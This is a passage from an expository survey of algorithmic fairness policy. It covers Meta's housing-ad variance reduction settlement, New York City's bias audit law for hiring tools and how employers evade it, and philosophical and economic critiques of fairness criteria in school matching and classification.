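In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that a consulting firm, Guidehouse, would check Meta's compliance. Guidehouse had issued five reports by October 2024, according to the department's online summary of the case. However, Imana and colleagues point out that Meta pays the firm and supplies the totals that Guidehouse checks. Guidehouse can confirm that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but it does not run test ads and receives no information about costs.

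### What the terms allowed

Imana and colleagues found three ways in which Meta could meet the targets without helping many people. The first is that the variance is calculated from views, not viewers. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have the same number of views, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience is also half men and half women.

The targets also give every ad above the minimum size equal weight, so an ad with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet them by correcting small ads and leaving the largest alone. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed a variance of 10%. In the researchers' sample of nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the 1.3 billion views. The researchers do not show that Meta did this, and housing ads may vary less in size than political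 ones. They recommend separate targets for small and large ads, which would stop Meta from meeting the targets by correcting only small ads.

The third weakness is that Meta may reduce a disparity by showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to more people in the other. Critics call this levelling down. The job ad in the table above was a milder case, in which men lost more views than women gained.

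### What the system did in tests

To measure the system's effect, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. Meta's rules require that label on real housing ads, so the researchers used six ads for other things, including golf, a hair product, universities and insurance. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for a day. They tested every ad for both gender and race on three audiences, for a total of 36 pairs.

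The system reduced racial skew, lowering the race variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance had less room to fall because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

The way the researchers estimated the eligible ratios makes these results look better. Outsiders cannot see those ratios, so the researchers averaged the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. But a separate calculation, from the number of Facebook accounts that matched the researchers' lists, gave almost the same ratios. The change is also large enough to see without a baseline. In one set of tests, the audience for the hair product was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

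With the system on, however, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. This hurt both advertisers, who got a smaller audience for the same budget, and users, fewer of whom saw the ads. In four of the six tests with the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. In a fifth, it lost many viewers in one group without gaining a similar number in the other.

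Each pair of ads ran on two separate audiences to keep the ads from competing with each other, so some of the difference within a pair could reflect competition from different advertisers. The averages over 36 pairs are more reliable than any single comparison, but because the ads were small, they may not apply to a large property company's campaign.

### A cheaper way to balance an audience

Imana and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each group. In the great majority of 36 comparisons with Meta's system, this reached more people in every group and cost less per person. An equal budget does not guarantee an equal audience, because some groups are more expensive to reach. Even so, the result suggests that much of the extra cost came from Meta's design rather than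 from fairness itself.

Advertisers could not easily do this themselves. Most do not know the race of the people they want to reach, and Celis and colleagues note that platforms often reject campaigns aimed at one group for fear of discrimination. The settlement also bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe race or sex. Meta could split the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes. But it would then be sorting users by race to show them housing ads, and the Justice Department's complaint had accused it of intentionally classifying users by protected characteristics. Equalising access is a different purpose, but a court might still have to decide whether that makes the sorting lawful.

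Meta could also keep its system but change who pays for it. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an ad get at least as many views with the system as without it, or changing how the auction sets prices so that Meta shares the cost. Either change would give Meta a financial reason to look for a cheaper method. It has no such reason while advertisers pay.

### Targets with an end date

The settlement provided for court oversight and regular review of Meta's compliance through June 27, 2026. The Fair Housing Act applies to housing ads regardless, but the numerical targets and Guidehouse's reviews came from the settlement.

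Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which offer some evidence of how it performs without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result with no correction than to the 43–44% under the housing label. The variance also stayed above the 10% threshold used for housing. The comparison covers only one ad on three audiences, and Meta has not published its targets for job and credit ads, so it is unclear whether the system missed its targets or had weaker ones.

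## Employers' incentives under bias audit laws

Meta agreed to numerical targets in its settlement, but a bias audit law only requires an employer to compare how its hiring software treats people of different sexes and races and to publish the results. In the screening models, applicants responded strategically to the employer's rule, whereas here the employer responds to a regulator's rule. It can comply, stay silent or arrange its hiring so that the rule does not apply.

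### The inspection game

The condition for deterring unjustified heart devices applies here too, with the cost of complying, c, as what a firm gains by breaking the rule. If p is the chance of getting caught and F the penalty, a firm that cares only about money complies if

p × F > c.

If complying costs $20,000 and the penalty is $100,000, the regulator has to catch more than one violator in five. (These numbers are invented.)

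The regulator is also a player, because inspections cost money. Suppose an inspection costs k and catching a violator is worth b to the regulator. If every firm complied, the regulator would have no reason to inspect, but if it never inspected, no firm would comply. In equilibrium, the regulator therefore inspects a random share c/F of firms, where c is the cost of complying and F is the penalty, and a share k/b of firms break the rule. If k is $5,000, b is $25,000, and c is a fifth of F, both shares are 20%. Doubling the penalty halves inspections but leaves violations at 20%, because the regulator needs fewer inspections to deter firms. Cheaper inspections reduce violations. If an inspection costs more than catching a violator is worth, the regulator never inspects and no firm complies.

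A regulator that can commit to inspecting slightly more than 20% of firms gets all of them to comply. But it then pays for inspections that find no violations, which makes the inspections vulnerable to budget cuts.

Bias audit laws complicate the firm's choice in two ways. The firm may be able to change how it uses its software, at a cost s, so that the law no longer covers it. Publishing an unfavourable audit can also expose the firm to discrimination claims, with an expected cost L. The firm then complies only if

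c + L < p × F and c + L < s.

A firm learns the result only after paying for the audit. If the result is good, L is small and the firm publishes. If it is bad, the firm may prefer to withhold it and risk the fine. Most published audits would then be favourable even if many tools had bad results.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to that office. It also covers employment agencies. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These duties fall on the employer, not the vendor that built the tool.

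For a tool that selects candidates, the audit reports

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result. However, under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 therefore publishes evidence that somebody could use against it.

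The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
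- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose an employer weights a software score at 40% and an interview and work experience at 30% each, and the law covers the software. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for experience, the law no longer applies, although most decisions would probably stay the same. The employer's loss from leaving the law's scope, s, can therefore be close to zero. Outsiders also cannot see the weights.

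### How employers responded

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, during the law's first months, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with job openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to lower-paid work.

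It is hard to tell how many of the others broke the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the audit deep in its website or have decided not to post a bad result. Some employers may have sent notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance", because a missing audit or notice does not show whether the employer was required to provide one.

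The researchers also contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but kept them elsewhere. This avoids algorithmic bias in those jobs, but nobody has to audit the human decisions that replace the tools, so the effect on discrimination is unknown.

The audits that employers published were very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. The researchers also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, but they could not find out why. This is the pattern one would expect if firms publish only good results, although interviews cannot establish how many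 tools fall below 0.8, and some tools may have improved.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

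The 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the review left out employers that had posted nothing. The comparison therefore shows how well the city checked audits, but not how many employers were ignoring the law.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator advised the caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

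The department resembles a regulator for whom inspections are expensive. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and reported few complaints. Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance when applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone how much weight the score received.

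### The inequality with New York's figures

At $1,500 a day, a year of violations would cost $547,500, which *Null Compliance* gives as the theoretical maximum. The city found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. Treating this as a 1 in 17 chance of detection gives an expected fine of

1/17 × $547,500 ≈ $32,200.

This is only an illustration, since some of the 17 may not be violations and the city is unlikely to impose the maximum penalty. If a proper audit costs $20,000, a firm with a good result would still benefit from complying.

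Now consider a firm that expects a bad result. Suppose that publishing it would raise the chance of a $365,000 settlement by ten percentage points, for an expected cost of $36,500. The total cost of complying is then $56,500, well above the expected fine. (The settlement figure is what the company iTutorGroup agreed to pay in 2023 in a federal case over automated hiring. That case concerned age, which New York's audits do not measure, so it indicates only the possible scale.)

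A firm that posts nothing may face even less risk, because a review of posted audits will never reach it. If there is a 10% chance that somebody complains and a 25% chance that the complaint reaches the department, the expected fine is

0.10 × 0.25 × $547,500 ≈ $13,700,

even if the department recognises every violation that people report to it. At the 1 in 17 rate, it falls to about $800.

To make the firm with the bad result comply, the city would need to catch about 10% of violators and fine them for a full year. If it fined them for only 30 days, the total would be at most $44,000, and the firm would withhold the result even if it were certain to be caught.

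### Passing an audit without becoming fairer

Employers that publish audits can still influence the results, most simply by choosing the data. The city lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool if the employer contributed its own data or is new to the tool. Pooling could, for example, hide one employer's poor result.

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
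|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 4,500 of 9,000 | 4,320 of 9,000 | 0.96 |
| Pooled | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,620 of 10,000 | 0.92 |

The employer can post the ratio of 0.92 without changing how it hires. The employers in the pool can even be filling different kinds of job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also lets employers leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose the choice.

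An employer that does not record applicants' race and sex may lack enough historical data for an audit. It can then use test data, for which the city requires only an explanation of where the data came from. This gives employers a reason not to collect the information that would best reveal bias.

Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exception is meant to avoid unreliable figures from small samples, but *Null Compliance* found that employers omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. The city's rules still require the summary to include the excluded group's selection or scoring rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

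The prescribed metric can miss a disparity even when the data are complete. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, men are nine times as likely as women to get an interview.

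The audit also does not guarantee that the tool will behave the same way afterwards. An audit is valid for a year, and the rules do not require a new one when the vendor updates the model. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors typically cannot see the vendor's software or training data. A vendor could supply results from a version or setting that differs from the one employers use. The researchers could not tell whether any vendor had done this, but they cite research on air pollution that found regulated firms and outside auditors had reported false data.

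### Making audits harder to manipulate

An audit is manipulation-proof if no tool consistent with the evidence the auditor saw could have a materially different result. Most audits based on records the firm has chosen would fail this test. Suppose a tool assessed 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selected half of the men. The firm hands over the records of all the men but only 800 of the women, 48% of whom the tool selected. The impact ratio appears to be 0.96. But if the tool rejected all 200 missing women, the true selection rate for women is 38.4% and the ratio is 0.77. The auditor cannot rule this out from the records supplied.

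The auditor would learn more from fewer records by choosing them at random. A random sample of 400 of the women would usually estimate their selection rate to within about four percentage points. The firm must not know in advance which records the auditor will request, or it could treat those applicants differently. The vendor would also have to commit to one version of the model before the auditor chooses the sample, for example by depositing a digital fingerprint of it that inspectors could later compare with the software in use.

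New York's rules require none of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Random sampling would protect only the measurement, so an audit could still report an uninformative metric, and an employer could still decide that the law does not cover its tool.

*Null Compliance* proposes that bias audit laws cover any tool that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer says it uses the result. It also recommends a common repository for audits, which would make missing ones easier to notice. The study suggests a minimum impact ratio, which would give employers a reason to fix a bad tool but would also increase the reward for manipulating the data.

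### What changed in 2026

Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint procedures, closer reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to look for violations proactively or to investigate why it received so few complaints. By August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed the failures people could report and linked to an online form.

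The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has since given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new Research and Analytics Division and a more aggressive approach under Sam Levine, who became commissioner at the start of that year after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. These changes should make inspections easier and detection more likely, but the department will also need staff for its new priorities in pricing and subscriptions.

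The audit law still has the same scope test and fines. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not amend the audit requirement.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two state laws that give employers different incentives. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so using a biased tool can be a violation even if the employer has published nothing. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires disclosure instead of audits but lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, although they are likely to bring only the favourable results to court.

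## What the models count as fair

A game-theoretic model can correctly predict how people will respond to a rule and still lead to a rule that serves a poor aim. Some critics argue that the usual aims ignore injustices outside the model. Others object to the fairness constraints themselves, arguing that a rule should be judged by how well off it leaves people.

### Ideal rules and unjust starting points

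Philosophers call a theory of justice "ideal" if it describes the institutions of a just society, where people start from fair conditions and follow the rules. In *The Normative Gap*, Hitzig (2019) argues that mechanism design closely resembles ideal theory and so has the same difficulty in an unjust society. A school-matching model starts from families' preferences, schools' priorities and the number of seats, and leaves out how these came about. A rule that would be just among families with equally good schools nearby may not be just in a segregated city.

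Boston's 2005 redesign of school assignment made it safe for families to rank schools honestly, but it did not change which families lived near good schools. Hitzig argues that matching algorithms are based on a particular principle of justice, equality of opportunity, which a community may not share. A district that wants integrated schools, for example, cares about where students are placed as well as their chance to apply.

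Designers can reply that the district chooses the goals and the algorithm only serves them. There is good evidence for this. Boston's School Committee chose between two strategy-proof rules after economists explained how they differed. In 2014, Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, showed San Francisco officials that a proposal to rank local children above those from underserved neighbourhoods would make access less equitable. The district then rejected it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adjusts its assignments before announcing them so that each school reflects the city's economic mix. An algorithm can therefore serve goals other than satisfying preferences.

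The reply is weaker when the designers also decide which options the district sees. Both rules Boston compared took the existing schools and their locations as given. Li (2017), in *Ethics and Market Design*, argues that designers should not judge markets only by how well they satisfy preferences, and should stay neutral between reasonable ethical positions. That seems right, but it requires designers to present options that follow from different positions, including some that their usual criteria would rank low.

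### Preferences over unequal options

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi question what a district can learn from families' ranked lists. They dispute the assumptions that people have fixed preferences, that a ranking captures everything they need, and that combining rankings shows what is best for the whole group.

Suppose a city has a good school on one side and a weak one on the other, each with enough seats for the children nearby. Families near the weak school would prefer a good school close to home, but the only good school is an hour away, so they rank the weak one first. The algorithm gives every child their first choice. The assignment is efficient and free of justified envy, and nobody had a reason to lie, yet half the children go to a weak school.

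San Francisco's African American Parent Advisory Council objected that underserved students had to leave their communities to reach good schools, and asked the district to create strong programmes in their neighbourhoods. A parent cannot put that request on a list of existing schools. Robertson and Salehi add that families with money can also respond by leaving for private schools.

Preferences also depend on what other people say. White, economically advantaged parents told the researchers that their peers strongly preferred a small set of schools, and earlier research suggests that schools with this reputation often have more white and advantaged students. If the algorithm satisfies these preferences, it can reproduce the segregation that helped form them.

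Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weight features such as distance and language programmes, giving them a say over the order of priorities, and holding public discussions about the system. These changes would let people express more, but discussions take time, and parents with flexible jobs might dominate them. The researchers recognise this and recommend help with transport and childcare.

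Robertson and Salehi's argument does not justify ignoring families' lists, because a parent without a car knows better than the district how hard an hour's journey would be for the family. They accept that preferences can be useful, especially where participants have similar power and resources. But a high share of first-choice placements shows only that the district satisfied the lists it received, not that families had good options.

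### Two standards for Boston's menus

People who agree that access to schools should be just can still rank the same plan differently. Levinson (2015), in *The Ethics of Pandering in Boston Public Schools' School Assignment Plan*, judges Boston's home-based menus both by whether children have an equal opportunity to attend good schools and by whether the plan helps increase the number of good schools.

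To assess equal opportunity, Levinson looked up the school menus for two addresses. A child in West Roxbury, a middle-class neighbourhood, could choose among schools with 339 kindergarten seats in the top two tiers. A child in Dorchester, where the child poverty rate was almost six times as high, had 268 such seats. Dorchester also had about three times as many young children per square mile. If competition rises in proportion to that density, the child in West Roxbury had almost four times as many top-tier seats per competitor. This estimate is rough, but it agrees in direction with the seat shares that O'Brien and colleagues later calculated.

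The district could have made access more equal by removing some good schools from the best menus. Levinson argues that this might have driven middle-class families away. In Boston, 26% of school-age children, and 47% of white children, did not attend the district's schools. Schools with fewer poor students tend to get better results, partly because better-off families bring money and political influence. In 2014, for example, a largely middle-class parents' group helped defeat a bill on charter schools that could have cost the district $100 million or more.

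Suppose the district has to choose between these plans. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Better-off children's chance of a good school | Poorer children's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal menus, many better-off families leave | 40% | 40% |
| Menus that favour better-off families, most stay | 70% | 45% |

The plan in the top row is better for equal opportunity, but the one below it has more good places. Levinson calls the unequal plan "pandering", which means favouring people who are already unjustly privileged because doing so tends to benefit everyone. Pandering might be defensible when a district cannot remove the underlying inequality. Levinson does not think either standard should always take priority, and would weigh the size of the disparity against the size of the gain.

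The defence depends on a forecast. If poorer children's chance under the unequal plan were 35% instead of 45%, the plan would benefit other families by making poorer children worse off. The unchanged share of Boston kindergartners in Tier 1 and Tier 2 schools does not show whether the forecast is right. Levinson describes the tiers as rankings, with the top two covering the better half of the city's schools, so about half of the schools would still be in those tiers even if every school improved.

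### Equal offers and unequal standing

Both of Levinson's standards concern who gets what. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that equality is also about how people relate to one another, and that equals owe each other reasons that both can accept. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) uses a hiring game to show that a firm can meet the usual fairness criteria while treating its workers as inferiors.

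The players are a firm, a job candidate and the rest of the labour market. The firm needs a worker and the candidate needs a job, so each starts with a payoff of −1. The firm offers a wage w between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, the payoffs are

candidate: w − 1

firm: 2 − w.

The candidate's gain and the firm's gain always add up to 1, and a wage of 1.5 splits the total equally. If the candidate refuses, the market determines the wage the candidate gets elsewhere and what the firm has to pay someone else.

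Suppose the market would set both of these wages at 1.5, but the firm and the candidate believe the candidate could get nothing elsewhere. The firm offers 0 and the candidate accepts.

| What happens | Candidate's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The firm offers 0 and the candidate accepts | −1 | 2 |
| The firm offers 1.5 and the candidate accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The candidate refuses and both turn to the market | 0.5 | 0.5 |

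The candidate would do better to refuse the offer but, having accepted it, never learns what they could get elsewhere. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player chooses a best response to their own beliefs, and those beliefs have to be right only about what actually happens in the game. If both players instead believed the candidate could get 1.5 elsewhere, an offer of 1.5 would also be an equilibrium.

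Fish and Stark call an equilibrium "blatantly unfair" if it gives one player a payoff of zero or less when another equilibrium would give both a positive payoff. The low-offer equilibrium meets this definition. Yet a firm that offers 0 to every candidate satisfies statistical parity, equalized odds and individual fairness, because it treats everyone alike. The firm need not dislike any group, and all the candidates are equally productive. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, employers' low expectations eventually make one group less qualified.

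An auditor also cannot detect the problem by studying the firm's rule alone. Under the same rule, a candidate with the false belief is trapped by the offer of 0, while a candidate who knows the market wage refuses it and ends up with 0.5.

The game provides no evidence about how often this happens in real labour markets. It also shows the lack of a minimum standard more clearly than it shows unequal standing. A regulator that maximised the smaller of the two payoffs would require an equal split without needing any theory of social relations. Fish and Stark acknowledge that their definition is compatible with this welfare-based approach. They expect the two approaches to diverge in more complicated settings, where people disagree about what each of them needs, but they leave a full model of relational equality to future work.

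### Fairness at everyone's expense

Economists have also criticised fairness criteria for giving weight to something other than people's well-being. Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, argue that anyone who does this must sometimes favour a rule that makes everyone worse off. That violates the Pareto principle, which holds that one policy is better than another whenever everyone is better off under it.

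Their argument is about law, but it applies to any rule. A method that considers only well-being can be written as

W = F(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ),

where U₁ is the well-being of person 1, and so on. A method that also values fairness for its own sake adds x, a description of the situation:

Z = F(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ, x).

Suppose every driver is equally likely to cause an accident or be hurt in one. Under a negligence rule, drivers who cause harm pay compensation only if they were at fault, while under strict liability they always pay. An official thinks the negligence rule is fairer and adds 5 points to its score. Each person's well-being is 100 under negligence and 90 under strict liability, so the official chooses negligence and everyone is better off.

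Now suppose negligence cases become so expensive to run that well-being under that rule falls to 88. The official gives the rule 88 + 5 = 93 points and keeps it, although everyone would be better off with strict liability. The conflict remains even with a smaller bonus. With a bonus of 1, the official would still choose negligence if it gave everyone 89.5.

One objection is that real policies almost never make everybody worse off. Kaplow and Shavell reply that a principle is inconsistent with the Pareto principle if the two conflict in even one possible case. One could avoid the conflict by ignoring fairness whenever everyone would gain. They object that a two-cent change in one person's position could then switch the whole basis of the decision. That would be odd, but someone who cares about fairness might accept it.

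School matching is an example if we use a stronger version of the principle, which forbids passing up any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. In the earlier case, deferred acceptance blocked a trade that would have helped two students and left the third at the same school. Kaplow and Shavell would count any resentment families felt about such trades as a loss of well-being, but if nobody minded, they would see no reason to block the trade.

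The argument has less force against concern for disadvantaged groups. It uses a case in which everyone faces the same prospects, but members of groups A and B in the screening models already know that their costs differ. Kaplow and Shavell also exempt many concerns about the distribution of income, because a measure based only on well-being can give more weight to gains for the worse off. They keep this exemption in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2001), where they argue that legal policies should otherwise depend only on their effects on welfare.

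### A parity constraint that hurts both groups

Parity of selection is not exempt, because it depends on the gap between groups and not on how well off anyone is. Suppose a lender divides 100 applicants from each group into three bands by credit score. It earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on a default. Everyone in the high band would repay, as would 90% of the middle band and half of the low band. The lender must use one cut-off for both groups. (The numbers are invented.)

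| Bands accepted | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 20 | 0 | $40,000 |
| High and middle | 60 | 40 | 20 | $76,000 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0 | −$24,000 |

Without a constraint, the lender accepts the high and middle bands. If a regulator limits the gap between the groups to 10 people, the lender's cheapest option is to accept only the high band. This satisfies parity, but group A loses 40 loans, group B loses 20, and the lender loses $36,000.

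Separate rules for the two groups would avoid this, but they might not help B. The lender could accept 40 people from each group by turning away half of A's middle band at random, for an expected profit of $64,000. Group B would get the same 40 loans as it did without the constraint.

Hu and Chen (2020), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that the problem can arise in a standard machine learning method, the support vector machine, which draws a boundary between people it accepts and people it rejects. They limit how strongly group membership can be associated with a person's position relative to the boundary. The limit is ε, and a smaller ε is stricter. They measure each group's welfare by the share of its members who get a favourable decision.

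As the fairness tolerance ε falls, the decision boundary moves, but for a while no decisions change. Applicants therefore gain nothing, even though the classifier looks fairer and its training objective gets worse. At certain values of ε, the boundary moves past an applicant and changes that person's decision. Hu and Chen prove that this can take a favourable decision away from one person without giving one to anybody else. A decision-maker who always prefers the stricter constraint will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle.

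They tested this on census records that show whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Stricter constraints generally led to more favourable decisions for women and fewer for men, as intended. But both groups did better at a limit of about 0.045 than at the stricter limit of about 0.015. The experiment is evidence against assuming that a stricter constraint is always better, but it is not evidence against using one. The welfare measure is also crude, since a loan that ends in default may harm the borrower.

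Hu and Chen accept that a gap between groups can be objectionable in itself, even if closing it means fewer favourable decisions. A regulator who believes this can defend the stricter rule, but should be able to explain why equality is worth the loss.

### What welfare weights settle

A regulator that maximises a weighted sum of people's well-being, with every weight positive, will never choose a policy that leaves everyone worse off than another available one. In the lender's example, accepting only the high band would give a lower sum than accepting the high and middle bands, whatever positive weights the regulator chose for the two groups and the lender.

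Weights also make a trade-off explicit. Suppose policy P accepts 60 people from A and 40 from B, while policy Q accepts 50 and 48. Acceptance is worth the same to everyone, and an acceptance in B counts w times as much as one in A. Leaving the lender's profit aside, Q is better if

50 + 48w > 60 + 40w,

which means that w must be greater than 1.25. A regulator who chooses Q is therefore treating an acceptance in B as worth at least a quarter more than one in A.

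Hu and Chen show that the decisions of any optimal classifier are best for a planner with some set of welfare weights. An auditor could calculate these weights for a lender's classifier and ask the lender to defend them, even if the lender had never thought about welfare.

The regulator cannot determine from the calculation whether 1.25 is the right number. Finocchiaro and colleagues observe that economic models also rarely come with an explanation of how to interpret the difference between two people's weights. It might represent greater need, compensation for past discrimination or a judgement about merit, and people who agree on the number may disagree about the reason. In an earlier paper, *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018), Hu and Chen consider the approach especially useful where a government acts as the planner and can justifiably compare what different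 people gain. A private lender has no obvious authority to make that comparison for the public.

Someone must also decide what counts as well-being. If a district measures it by how highly a family ranked the school its child gets, a family that ranked a weak local school first and got it appears fully satisfied, and giving that family more weight will not reveal what it lacked. Test scores would capture the difference in schooling but leave out an hour's journey to school.

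Other complaints do not fit into a weighted sum. A student with justified envy objects that somebody with a weaker claim got the place, which may be a valid complaint even if the weighted sum is as high as possible. A worker may object to an employer's power to dictate terms even when the pay is good. A legislature or school board can decide how much these complaints should count against gains in welfare, but it needs a process that the people affected can accept. Asking those people to set the weights is not enough, because they may have a stake in the answer, as in the surveys about organ allocation.
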